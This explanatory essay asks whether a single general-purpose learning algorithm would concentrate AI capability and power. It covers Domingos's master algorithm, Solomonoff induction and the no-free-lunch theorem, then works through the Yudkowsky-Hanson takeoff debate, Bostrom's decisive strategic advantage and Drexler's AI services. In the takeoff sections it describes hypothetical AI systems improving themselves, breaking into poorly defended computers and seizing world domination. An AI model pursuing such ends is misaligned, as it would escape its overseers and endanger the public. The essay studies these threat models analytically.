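# Would a single general-purpose learning algorithm concentrate capability and power?

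## What a general-purpose learner is, and what can be concentrated

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written steps. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns the examples into a trained model, which can then do a task such as reading X-rays, playing chess or writing software. A general-purpose learner is a single learning algorithm that can acquire skill in almost any field, given suitable data and computing power.

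For decades, AI researchers used different methods for different tasks. They have since mostly converged on one, which raises the question of who will control it. The owner of the best version might pull far ahead of everyone else, and might even gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Capability might instead stay spread among many developers. Or the algorithm might matter little, and whoever has the computing power and customers will win regardless of which one is used. Part of this disagreement is about what the terms mean, so this section defines them first.

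### One algorithm for all knowledge

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, put the idea in its strongest form in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*. Its central hypothesis, quoted in Gilbey's (2015) review, also titled *The Master Algorithm*, is that "a single, universal learning algorithm" could work out from data everything that people have ever known or ever will know. In Worrall's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives* (2015), Domingos said the algorithm would discover Newton's law of gravity from data on planetary motions and inclined planes, and would learn to diagnose and cure cancer from enough patient records. In Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), he compared it with the universal Turing machine, the theoretical design for one computer that can carry out any computation. The master algorithm would be as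 general for induction as that machine is for deduction.

In *Banking on data* (Hamilton, 2016), Domingos divides machine learning into five schools and says each has solved one problem. Symbolists learn rules that combine into chains of reasoning. From "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal", for example, their method recovers the missing rule that humans are mortal. Connectionists build neural networks and use backpropagation to find which of a network's adjustable numbers caused an error. Evolutionaries breed and mutate programs to discover structure, Bayesians keep track of uncertainty with probabilities, and analogizers carry solutions over from similar cases. Domingos's lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, sketch a plan to merge the schools by writing knowledge as logical formulas and giving each formula a numerical weight. An evolutionary search would propose the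 formulas, backpropagation would set the weights, and Bayesian probability would score the result. Domingos, Kok and colleagues had already built the weighted logic for this plan in *Markov Logic*. It did not take over the field, which *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) attributes to the amount of computation needed to draw inferences with it.

In *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the case for the hypothesis incoherent because its arguments use "single" and "universal" in different senses. One argument starts from the uniform structure of the brain's cortex, which suggests a single mechanism. Yet elsewhere in the book, Domingos is willing to accept a master algorithm that combines the votes of several very different algorithms. This objection seems right, and it matters for concentration because a combination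 of algorithms from a dozen laboratories might count as "single" even though no single party would own it.

### An ideal that nobody can run

There is also a mathematical version of the universal learner. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed to predict any sequence of data by considering every computer program that could have produced it, and giving the short programs the most weight. Write the data so far as a string of bits, x. Solomonoff induction then assigns x the probability

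M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of that program in bits. This is the form in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). A ten-bit program counts for 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program for about a millionth. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). After 01010101, the program "repeat 01" is short and dominates the sum, while programs that print those eight digits and then do something else are longer and count for less.

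Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) derives in a few lines. A predictor's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. M is a weighted sum that includes every computable rival, so M(x) is at least any rival's probability for x times that rival's weight. Taking logarithms shows that a rival that needs k bits to describe can beat Solomonoff induction by at most k bits of log loss in total, however long the sequence is.

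No computer can carry out the sum, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and by Alan Turing's result on the halting problem no general procedure can tell which ones. A cleverer formula would not help, because every learner that runs on a real machine will miss some pattern that a computer could produce. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit, output a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half, and repeat this for every bit that follows. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence.

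Researchers disagree about how much the ideal explains about real systems. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the most capable AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and with a convenient choice of language any working method counts as an approximation. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which helps but leaves open how close any real system comes to the ideal. Whichever view is right, knowing the best algorithm is different from being able to use it. Solomonoff's formula has been public for six decades and has made nobody powerful, because nobody can run it.

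### Why there is no free lunch, and why it matters less than it seems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem appears to rule out a general-purpose learner. Under the theorem, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on average on cases they have not seen. For yes-or-no questions, they are right half the time.

The proof works by counting, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible answer for 0. One function that fits is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and it returns 9 for 0. Nothing in the data favours 0 over 9. The preference for 0 comes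 from a bias towards certain kinds of function, which the learner must already have. Past experience alone cannot supply that bias, because learning which bias works is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies.

The no free lunch theorem assumes that every possible problem is equally likely, and almost all possible problems are noise. At most about one bit string in half a million has a description at least twenty bits shorter than the string itself. Real data tends to have simple patterns, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) showed this by compressing a range of real datasets. The paper also tested whether neural networks are biased towards such patterns. The researchers rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays as if they were pictures, and fed them to networks designed for photographs.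 The networks still generalised, and the researchers could prove bounds on their error. Language models, even ones with random settings and no training, gave higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that knowing the world is not uniformly random is not enough to choose an algorithm. The algorithm has to be "aligned" with the problems that actually come up. This is correct, and the experiments matter because they are evidence of such a match for the datasets tested and for one family of learners, though they do not prove that the match holds everywhere. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the stricter conclusion that no notion of general learning exists apart from some distribution of tasks.

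Even if all of this is true, a learner that handles the tasks people care about but fails on random noise is general enough to change who holds power. Domingos would not object to these points. Collins (2017) notes in *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm* that Domingos's book discusses the theorem and the need for bias. His master algorithm also takes prior knowledge as an input alongside data.

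### The nearest thing today

When Davis wrote his SIAM News review, he could fairly describe machine learning as a field of handcrafted algorithms for narrow tasks, but that description is now out of date. Goldblum and colleagues trace how neural networks replaced specialised systems for image and text tasks, and how one type of network, the transformer, came to handle all of these tasks.

The usual recipe has two stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Backpropagation then slightly adjusts every weight to make the text that actually came next more probable. Repeated over an enormous and varied body of text, this produces a model with broad knowledge and some ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Pretraining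 reduces log loss, the same quantity for which Solomonoff induction has its guarantee. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. These tasks often have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of scientists, found that gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

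The recipe is much the same for law, biology and programming, and mostly the data and the tasks differ. That makes it a general-purpose learner in the sense used here. It is not the master algorithm, since people still choose the data and decide what counts as success. According to Eye on AI's *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?*, Domingos himself considers transformers impressive but incomplete and says nobody has found the master algorithm yet.

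### Five things to own

Talk of "owning" such a learner runs together at least five things: the algorithm, the trained model, compute, data and customers.

The algorithm is know-how, made up of the network's design, the training recipe and the many small tricks that make the recipe work. Much of it can be written in a paper or remembered by an engineer. The trained model is the file of weights that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it many times over. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's current skills, but not the recipe for a better successor. If a rival learns the recipe instead, it still has to gather the data and pay for the training before it has a model with any skills.

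Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, requires chips, buildings and electricity, and two firms cannot use the same chip at the same moment. Data is only partly exclusive, because anyone can collect public text but only a hospital has its own patients' records. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor can substantially beat their ideal learner only if it already contains information about the data which the learner lacks, and that no algorithm can create such information. This suggests that a better algorithm elsewhere cannot fully replace private records. Customers bring in revenue and often more data, and Domingos was already worried in 2016 that companies would lock them in.

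Customers can often use a model without owning it or knowing how it was made. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use for $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods.

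### Four kinds of concentration

"Concentration" has four meanings here. Concentration of capability means that one or a few actors have far more capable AI than everyone else. Concentration of access means that only a small group is allowed to use the most capable systems. Market concentration means that a few sellers make most of the sales. Concentration of political power means that a small group can make decisions for a society and no one else can check those decisions.

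If one company had a model that found software flaws far better than any other, and sold its services to anyone, capability would be concentrated even though access was open. If the company then limited the model to forty banks because it was worried about hackers, access would be concentrated too, but the market would still be as crowded as before, with hundreds of other firms selling security software to everyone else. If it later drove all those firms out of business, it would have a monopoly but would not govern anyone, since a court could still break it up and a legislature could still ban its product.

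Parts of this have happened. Anthropic offered one underlying model in two versions, as TechSpot reported: Claude Mythos 5 for a small circle of trusted partners, and Fable 5 for everyone else. OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So access can be narrow even when more than one developer has the capability. Anthropic also remained subject to state authority despite having a strong model. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

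The four may still be related. A lead in capability may well tend to produce a monopoly, and a monopoly may tend to produce political power, but each step needs its own argument.

### Danger to whom?

Gilbey's review of Domingos touches on two dangers. One is that the people in control might endanger the public. For example, Domingos told Worrall that a state that intercepts everyone's messages does not have the staff to read them, and that learning algorithms remove that limit. The other is that the people in control might themselves be in danger, either from a system that does not do what they intend or from rivals, governments and insiders who want to take it from them. Reducing one danger can increase the other. Strict secrecy around a model makes it harder to steal, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what its owners are doing with it.

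## The case that one learner would put its owner far ahead

The best-known argument for a single winner comes from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky developed it in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself very fast.) Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to the discussion site LessWrong. Bostrom worked out the timing more carefully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

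Neither author writes the argument out as a list, but it comes to five premises:

1. General intelligence rests on a compact method, one that is short compared with all the skills it makes possible.
2. An improvement to that method raises performance in every field at once.
3. The owner needs little from outside suppliers to keep improving.
4. The owner can keep the method secret.
5. The owner can use the resulting lead before others catch up.

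If all five hold, the owner ends up with a decisive strategic advantage. Using the word "owner" assumes that the people who build the system also control it. Both authors doubt that, and Bostrom thinks the system itself would be the more immediate holder of the power. For now, this report assumes that the owner stays in charge.

### A compact method

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the first premise is the difference between people and chimpanzees. By his figures, the two species share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Their brains have much the same overall anatomy, and their lines split only a few million years ago. Yet only humans build spacecraft. Evolution had no time to add separate modules for chemistry, metallurgy and other such fields, and our ancestors had no use for them anyway. So a fairly small set of changes must have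 produced an ability that works in all these fields. Bostrom makes a similar comparison on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

Yudkowsky also argues that programmers could move suddenly ahead of their rivals by finding one insight into intelligence that covers many separate cases, if such an insight exists. He imagines creatures that evolved the ability to add five to things, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on through the special cases. General addition never offered them much, because the special cases already covered most of what they met. A person who understands addition can handle all the cases, and calculus did something similar for a huge set of problems in physics.

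Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual progress, has a good reply to the chimpanzee comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those skills went unused for a long time, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful improvements and would make the easy ones early. Yudkowsky answered that human brains evolved for things like chipping flint and outwitting other humans, yet turned out general enough to build a nuclear plant. The blogger came away thinking that the comparison deserves little weight.

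That seems right about the speed of the change, but Christiano's reply does little to refute the first premise. He says that simple changes to a chimpanzee might make it much better at designing technology, which is close to saying that the method is compact. The premise would be false if competence came mainly from a great mass of separate knowledge and small tricks, as Hanson believes. In that case, a small change to the brain might matter only because it let people accumulate such knowledge over thousands of years.

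### One improvement, every field

Yudkowsky argued that a machine with human skill at work such as biology research would be able to do other work too, because such research draws on planning, abstraction and the ability to form new hypotheses. He compared a machine that could do only that one job to a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. The machinery for making toasters would be able to make the other products. He did not deny that a machine could be good at only one thing, as Deep Blue was when it beat the world chess champion. Bostrom adds that a system good enough at improving intelligence could build whatever skills it lacked, including social ones.

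Today's pretraining and reinforcement learning give the premise some support, since one model can learn law, biology and programming. But the premise also requires that when the owner improves the method, all those skills improve together, and by enough to matter.

The argument would fail if different fields had different bottlenecks. Suppose a new training method doubles what a model learns from practice on problems with checkable answers. Its owner might move far ahead in mathematics and programming. But progress in medicine might be limited by the supply of patient records or the time a clinical trial takes, so a rival with a worse method and better records could stay ahead in that field.

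### UberTool, and doing without suppliers

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. The company spends millions on improving them repeatedly, sells a few minor patents, and keeps the important advances to itself. Eventually its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

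Hanson then pointed out that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying the UberTool idea. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team with a self-improving AI is any more plausible.

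Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to outrun the world. One reason was that his tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting saves typing, but the hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that the tools couldn't change. If Engelbart overestimated the share of the work spent on typing by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would really have been 2%.

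Most of the progress Engelbart relied on also took place elsewhere, in chip factories and other people's software. If a team makes a share s of the progress it uses, and its private tools speed up its own work by a fraction g, its overall progress speeds up by only

s × g

If a team produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, working 50% faster increases that progress by half of one percent (0.01 × 0.5). Repeating the process does not help much if each gain leads to a smaller one. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then 1%. The team becomes about 1.67 times as productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), but the outside world has a thousand times as many brains.

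An AI could be different because, unlike other tools, it can do the thinking. As it took over more of the work that outside engineers now do, s would rise towards 1, and each improvement would speed up nearly everything that produces the next one. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out.

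Yudkowsky calls this swallowing the supply chain. He thought a modern computer sent back to 1950 would probably not let anyone take over the world, because the computing industry relies on chip factories. He thought a tiny factory that could copy itself and came with a library of designs might let someone do it.

This is a good answer to UberTool for the thinking part of the supply chain, but a weaker one for chips and power stations. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, though he called this a very rough guess. If he was right, the owner of the method would hardly need suppliers. But nobody has found such a method, and the ones that work need a lot of compute. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might rent more machines or break into poorly defended ones. Renting would leave the owner dependent on whoever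 supplies the machines, and breaking in would give everyone else a reason to respond. The premise is false as long as a supplier can stop the owner's progress by refusing to deliver.

### Keeping the secret

Many software companies sell a service without releasing the source code, so some secrecy is normal. Bostrom points out that cryptographers working for the British government secretly knew two of the central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. He also expects secrets to become easier to keep as AI replaces staff, because there will be fewer disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. A rival that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it.

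Yudkowsky had another reason to expect improvements to stay with the project that made them. In 2008 every project that aimed at general AI had its own design, so a change to one program was of little use to another. He noted that even two copies of the same program would have trouble exchanging what they had learned unless somebody designed a language for doing so.

That reason is weaker now. Developers have since converged on transformers and much the same training recipe, so a trick that works in one laboratory has a fair chance of working in the next. This convergence is some of the best evidence for the argument's first two premises, but it also weakens the argument as a whole by making it easier for a rival to use a stolen or rediscovered improvement. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help the argument either. As Hanson remarked, chimpanzees could not copy the human brain because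 useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, whereas people copy one another's inventions all the time.

How long the secret has to last depends on how progress happens, and Yudkowsky distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth, nobody wins everything even when all the participants hoard their discoveries. If it is steeper, hoarding lets one of them pull away and sharing prevents it. If it contains cliffs, participants could share everything up to a certain day, and the one that made the next discovery could still take over. He thought AI progress had cliffs, so a few days of secrecy might be enough. The premise that the secret will last long enough is false if rivals learn the method from departing staff, publications, theft or close study of the product before the owner is far ahead.

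### Using the lead in time

Bostrom calls an advantage decisive only if it is enough for "complete world domination", and how much is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Whether anyone gets that far depends, for Bostrom, on a comparison between two lengths of time. Call R the time the leader needs to rise from a level that rivals could soon match to one that they could not resist. Call L the time by which the nearest rival trails. A single winner is likely only if

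R < L

To estimate how far the leading AI project might be ahead of the next, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight. The gaps between the leader and the next country were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly complete that transition before another began. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

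Bostrom works through one of the less obvious cases in between, where the whole rise takes a year and the leader is six months ahead. The two projects overlap, but the leader could still win outright if the first nine months are slow and the AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, covering the rest in three months. The leader would finish in month 12, while the follower would reach the fast stretch only in month 15 and finish in month 18. The R that matters is therefore the three months of the fast stretch, which is shorter than the six-month lead.

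A short lead can also give a team a lot of extra research time. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who exist as software and think ten thousand times as fast as people. A team with a fifty-minute lead would then have nearly a year of research time to itself. He used this scenario to show how unstable a close race could become, though he did not expect this particular future.

*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, calls Bostrom's case for a short R one of the most controversial arguments in his book. The chimpanzee comparison does not settle the dispute. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans, scaled down to the history of AI, come to about one year, but admits that the comparison is forced. Even if the comparison were sound, a year falls in the middle of Bostrom's historical gaps and could mean one winner or several.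 *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that a gradual rise could also produce a single winner. That would require a long lead, which would make secrecy harder to maintain.

The owner must also turn capability into control in the time available. In the discussion under Katja Grace's (2014) *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano observed that a thousandfold gain in productivity would still leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. But he added that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Another reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, and others replied that disease and local rebels were a large part of why they won.

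A holder might also decline to use the advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and prominent thinkers, including Bertrand Russell, proposed threatening a first strike to preserve that monopoly, but the government did not make the threat. Bostrom attributes this partly to the enormous losses such a war would have caused, and expects that a much larger technological lead would reduce those losses and make conquest more tempting. Grace commented that the United States might have dominated the world this way, but that a small group within it would have found it hard to do so. The fifth premise is therefore false if rivals arrive too soon, if control takes too long to establish, or if the people who could seize it choose not to.

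### Why the argument needs every premise

A general-purpose learner could exist without producing a single winner. If researchers found a perfect one tomorrow and published it, the first two premises would be true, but nobody would have a lead because everyone would have the method. If one company kept it secret but had to buy its chips from a firm that also supplied its competitors, the chip maker could set the price or the pace. If the company made its own chips but needed five years to pull away, and a rival was one year behind, two companies would end up with very capable systems. If the method were instead a bundle of tricks that each helped in one field, it would not be a general learner, and different companies could lead in different fields.

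The number of premises also affects how confident anyone should be. If each of the five had, for illustration, an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A person could therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

Yudkowsky might object that his case does not depend on a single chain of reasoning. In 2008 he stressed that he was offering many reasons to expect a sudden jump, such as a key insight, a large new supply of computers or an AI that learns to do AI research, and that only some of them had to be right. This is a fair point about the jump, but it is weaker support for the claim that the owner would get far ahead, because the owner would still need the chips, the secret and enough time.

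## The case that capability would stay spread among many

Hanson doubts the first premise of the single-winner argument, that general intelligence rests on a compact method. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, is more open to the idea of a very powerful learning method, but he doubts that anyone would need to package it as one all-purpose system. Both describe futures in which many suppliers provide extremely capable AI.

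### Content and architecture

Hanson distinguishes a mind's architecture, the general design by which it learns and reasons, from its content, the particular facts and skills it has acquired. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a blog post about the 2011 debate at Jane Street, he argues that one team could take over the world only if it found a very powerful insight into architecture. Its AI would then have to find more such insights faster than all the other teams combined, even if those teams shared their results. The AI would also have to go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks. Fast chips would not give the team this advantage, because its rivals have chips too.

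Hanson thinks insights of that size are very rare. He writes that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, or when a team combined many small contributions, as IBM did with its quiz-playing program Watson. He also supports his view with one of Yudkowsky's examples, Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that searched for new rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired its architecture, but Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was content, since a program that knows more can learn faster. Lenat then built a large store of knowledge called Cyc.

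Yudkowsky countered that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might mean that some brains have a better general design. Hanson answered that the correlation could also arise if brains differ in some shared chemical resource, or if people who are strong in one ability tend to have children with people who are strong in another. He attributed humans' success over chimpanzees to culture, which brings a species little benefit until the species has enough of it.

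Modern language models fit part of Hanson's account, since they depend on the content they absorb and on enormous amounts of compute. Cyc fits less well. Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and the method that worked is a fairly short procedure that learns content in nearly every field from text anyone can gather. So even if content matters more than architecture, it keeps capability spread out only where one company cannot easily collect that content, as with the know-how of engineers in a chip factory.

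### Small gains and shared results

Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy when much of it comes in a few large pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he notes that the performance of the best available locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. He says big ideas usually need many smaller ones to make them work, which spreads out their effect. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but not an unusual one by the standards of the previous seventy years of computing.

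If most gains are small, a team does badly on its own. Hanson argues that a firm can do well by keeping one team's work secret, but a nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would fall behind, because it depends on innovations in many fields. He thinks a human-level AI would need a range of skills more like a nation's than a firm's.

Suppose ten teams each find ten improvements a year, and each improvement makes any team that uses it 1% more productive. If nine of the teams share everything, each of them gets 90 improvements and becomes about 2.4 times as productive (1.01^90). The tenth team, working alone, becomes only about 10% more productive (1.01^10). It could do better by reading what the others publish and hiding its own results, but it would then be only about 10% ahead of them.

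Faster progress widens the gap, but by much less than it raises productivity. If each improvement is worth 5%, the nine teams become about 81 times as productive in a year, and a team that reads their work and hides its own is 63% ahead. By contrast, if a single discovery made one team 81 times as productive, that team would keep the whole lead for as long as it kept the discovery secret. This is why Hanson can expect even very rapid change to be spread across the world. The calculation assumes that most teams share, and that hidden improvements don't help a team find the next ones faster.

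Hanson's judgement also calls for some caution, because he said in the AI Impacts interview that human-level AI was at least a century away, and progress since has made that look much too slow. He could still be right that AI advances through many small gains rather than a few large ones, since small gains can arrive quickly. But he also described intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them useful for a limited range of jobs, and the breadth of current models is some evidence against that view.

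### Learning a task and doing it

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligent". People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he does his job well. Humans learn and perform with the same brain, but an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely release models that can translate or drive without learning anything more, so a customer can buy the skill without the ability to learn.

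Drexler calls the products AI services. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An excellent translation service might draw on broad knowledge of history, philosophy and engineering, but its job ends when it has produced the translation.

A set of such services could be generally intelligent because one of them would develop new services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A request goes to the service whose tile covers it, and if there is none, a development service adds a tile by training a new system or adapting an old one.

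AI could speed up AI research in the same way, with services that design and test models helping to produce better versions of themselves. No single system would have to rewrite its own code. The blogger Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, notes that Drexler had come to a similar view in nanotechnology, preferring factories that help build better factories to machines that copy themselves.

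On this view, a general-purpose learner is a shared tool that different companies use to make different products. Drexler expects the products to stay separate for the same reason human professions do. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another day to day, so specialists can learn them in parallel, and merging the work would bring little benefit.

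One of his examples also shows why dividing labour among specialists is not yet an argument for many owners. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language, though nobody had assigned them any. This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient, but all the specialists were parts of one system.

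Drexler leaves open whether AI services would have many owners. He writes that automated AI research is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, and that fast progress based on private tools could open wide gaps between the leader and everyone else. He also stresses the benefits of pooling experience. With cars, these benefits favour whoever has the largest fleet, because a developer that receives data from N cars collects a given amount of driving experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and can spread the cost of training over all N cars.

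### The size of innovations and the size of tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his response to the report, Hanson points out that he and Drexler are making different claims. Hanson argues that a single innovation rarely adds much, while Drexler argues that a single system can be efficient without doing many tasks.

Innovations could be small even if tasks are large. An airliner contains thousands of modest improvements from many firms, but it is sold as a single product. AI might likewise advance in small steps all over the world and still end up as a few huge systems, because a system that does everything works best. Conversely, one company might make an enormous discovery about learning and use it to sell ten thousand separate services, from tax advice to protein design. That company would have most of the capability even though each task was small.

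Hanson's claim therefore gives a stronger reason than Drexler's to expect capability to stay spread out. Drexler's supports that expectation mainly by implying that newcomers could enter more easily, since they could build a good service for one job without first matching the leader at every other job.

### Make or buy

Hanson compares how large an AI system should be with how large a firm should be. He thinks people who expect one AI to absorb every task are making a mistake similar to that of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to leave each industry with one monopolist and the monopolists to then merge into a few giants that ran everything. Hanson says most scholars now reject that prediction.

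Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice between making something and buying it. A carmaker tends to make a part itself if the part has to change with the car's design, or if it is hard to write a contract that specifies a good part. It buys ordinary bolts from another firm. Hanson argues that without reasons like these to be big, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He adds that some of what makes technology firms large has little to do with production, such as taxes on trade between firms but not within them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulations.

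The history is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Many of the economies that avoided universal monopoly had laws against monopolies, so they are a poor test of what unregulated firms would do. An economy without a single dominant firm can also contain industries with only two or three large firms, and AI might be one of those industries. But the choice between making and buying is still a useful way to think about AI services, because it replaces a vague dispute about general intelligence with questions about how closely the parts of a particular job have to be coordinated and whether anyone can specify what each part should deliver.

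### One drug, developed two ways

Suppose a company wants a new drug for a kidney disease and gives the whole programme to one system. The system reads the research, chooses a protein to target and designs molecules that should bind to it. It predicts which will be toxic, writes instructions for the laboratory, interprets the results and plans the clinical trial. If a molecule damages the livers of mice, the system can connect that result with everything it has already considered. It might alter the molecule, choose another protein, or go back to an early paper that contained signs of the problem.

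Now suppose the company buys services instead. One supplier ranks the proteins, another designs molecules, a third predicts toxicity, a contract laboratory runs the experiments and a fifth supplier plans the trial. A coordinating service passes the work along, and people approve the spending, the animal experiments and the trial itself. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules often require such oversight in biomedical research. The company can replace the toxicity service when a better one appears, or pay a competitor to look for faults in the chosen molecule. A hospital can select patients with its own service and keep its records to itself.

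Problems arise where one supplier's work depends on another's. The toxicity service might return only a score when the molecule's designer needs to know what caused the damage. The two suppliers would then have to exchange much more information, or one would have to take over the other's job.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thinks that many complex tasks are hard to divide among specialized services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. He also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If choosing proteins, designing molecules and planning trials all require the ability to weigh evidence, it may take less work to build that ability once.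 The service that coordinates the others would also need a broad understanding of the world, so it might have to be a general system.

Shah makes a different objection, based on the performance of end-to-end training, in which one training process adjusts everything between the raw input and the final result. In computer vision and language processing, and increasingly in robotics, this method produced better systems than engineers had assembled from separate parts. Shah expects services to arrive first, because assembled systems need less compute, but expects a single system to outperform them at most tasks later. Ngo likewise expects services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. So even if both critics are right, many specialised suppliers could do well for a time.

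Drexler replies that a general system has many ends, and that it is unclear what training it end to end would mean. He gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A driving system should therefore do better if it can use a model of human behaviour trained on more than driving data. This is a good argument against training only on roads, but a single model trained on roads, playgrounds and everything else would have the same advantage, and developers went on to build something close to that.

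McCluskey worries more about how much human checking would slow the work. If people split the job of curing cancer into smaller tasks and verify each one, he thinks the cure might arrive hours or months later than if a single system worked alone. He expects most people to accept that delay for the sake of safety, but calls the example "close enough to be unsettling".

A delay matters more when the rest of the work is faster. Suppose the kidney programme needs 20 approvals that take a day each. They would add about 1% to five years of other work. If AI cut that work to 30 days, the same approvals would add two-thirds, and a competitor who skipped them would finish in 30 days instead of 50. Clinical trials will probably keep medicine far from that point for some time, but software has no comparable requirement.

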